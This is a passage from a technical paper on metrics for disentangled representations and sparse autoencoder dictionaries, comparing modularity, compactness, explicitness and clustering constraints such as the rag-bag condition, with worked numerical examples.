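where *P*ᵢ is code *i*'s row of the importance table, scaled to sum to 1, and *H*_K is its entropy with logarithms to base *K*, the number of factors. The weight ρᵢ is the code's share of all the importance in the table. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, give an example with two factors and two codes. One code has an importance of 1 for the first factor and 0 for the second, while the other code has 0.01 and 0.09. Hardly anything represents the second factor, yet the score is 0.957. Reporting each quarter separately, as DAME does, avoids hiding either end.

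### Three lists of requirements

Disentanglement researchers judge representations by three main properties. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) call them modularity, compactness and explicitness in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*. In a modular representation, each code carries information about at most one factor. In a compact one, only one or a few codes represent each factor. In an explicit one, a simple predictor can recover every factor. Julka, Wang and Granitzer (2024) note in *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* that other papers call these properties disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. "Completeness" in those papers is close to the clustering constraint and unrelated to coverage.

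| Requirement | Mapping criteria | Disentanglement | Clustering constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept per latent | Monosemanticity | Modularity | Homogeneity |
| One latent per concept | No redundancy | Compactness | Completeness |
| Every concept represented | Coverage | Explicitness | – |
| Concepts easy to read out | – | Explicitness | – |
| No unused latents | No dead latents | – | – |
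| Few latents active per input | Sparsity | – | – |
| Strays cost less in mixed groups | – | – | Rag bag |
| Many small errors cost more than one in a large group | – | – | Size versus quantity |

All three lists nearly match on the top two rows, but the completeness constraint covers only splits, while the other two lists cover both splits and duplicates. Eastwood and colleagues also report a size score, the number of factors divided by the number of codes, which indirectly penalises unused codes.

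Compactness is the most disputed of the shared requirements. Ridgeway and Mozer would drop it because several numbers can represent a concept better than one. For example, if a single number from 0° to 360° encodes an object's orientation, 1° and 359° are far apart even though the orientations are nearly the same. Encoding the angle's sine and cosine keeps them close together. The completeness constraint has the same weakness for any concept whose structure one direction can't represent.

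Compactness is also hard to measure. In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) copied each factor into two or four identical codes and ran the standard metrics. With a random forest as the predictor, the compactness score was 0.7 for two copies and 0.4 for four. With lasso, a linear method that pushes unneeded weights to zero, the score was the maximum of 1 in both cases, probably because lasso can use just one copy. Two other metrics, which subtract the second-best code's score from the best one's, gave 0 in both cases. Julka and colleagues point out that such a difference can't distinguish a factor with two codes from one with more. The local part of the Feature Monosemanticity Score is also a difference of this kind, so it has the same limit.

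More fundamentally, the mapping criteria and the disentanglement properties describe a perfect dictionary, whereas the clustering constraints specify how a metric should rank imperfect ones. Zhang and Sugiyama show that describing a perfect dictionary doesn't settle how to rank the others. To turn a condition such as "every latent has one concept" into a measure of error, we have to combine the errors of individual latents. The maximum, the sum and the mean are all acceptable, because each is zero only when every error is zero. The median isn't, because it can be zero while some latents are faulty. But the acceptable choices rank imperfect dictionaries differently. For example, repairing any latent except the worst leaves the maximum unchanged, so a metric that uses the maximum can violate homogeneity by giving the original and repaired dictionaries the same score.

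### Is a rag-bag condition needed?

Neither of the other lists has a rag-bag condition, and whether their requirements imply one depends on what we count. In the usual example, one latent is active on four tokens of concept A, another is active on one token each of B, C, D and E, and a stray token of concept F is added to one of them. In the table of marks, the two rows have two and four marks if F joins the clean latent, and one and five if it joins the noisy one. Each row should have one mark, so both cases have four surplus marks. If we instead count the latents that have exactly one concept, there are none in the first case and one in the second, so the second scores better, as the rag-bag condition requires.

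The disentanglement score *D* gets the order wrong. Suppose that only the latent active on a concept's tokens helps to predict that concept. A latent with *k* of the six concepts then has a weight of *k*/6 and an entropy of log *k* / log 6, so

$$D = 1 - \frac{\sum_i k_i \log k_i}{6 \log 6}$$

This gives 0.36 when F joins the clean latent and 0.25 when it joins the noisy one. The reversal occurs because *D* counts concepts instead of tokens. The clean latent represents only one concept, however many tokens it has, so keeping it clean adds little to the score.

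A list of criteria that describes only a perfect dictionary can omit the condition, because a perfect dictionary has no noisy latents. A metric for real dictionaries needs it, or something like it, because the top two rows of the comparison don't show whether a false activation does more harm in a clean latent or a noisy one. The results on dominance suggest that the condition has a limit, since it compares latents of equal size. A noisy latent in a real SAE may be one of the most dominant, and adding more false activations to it could distort many explanations.
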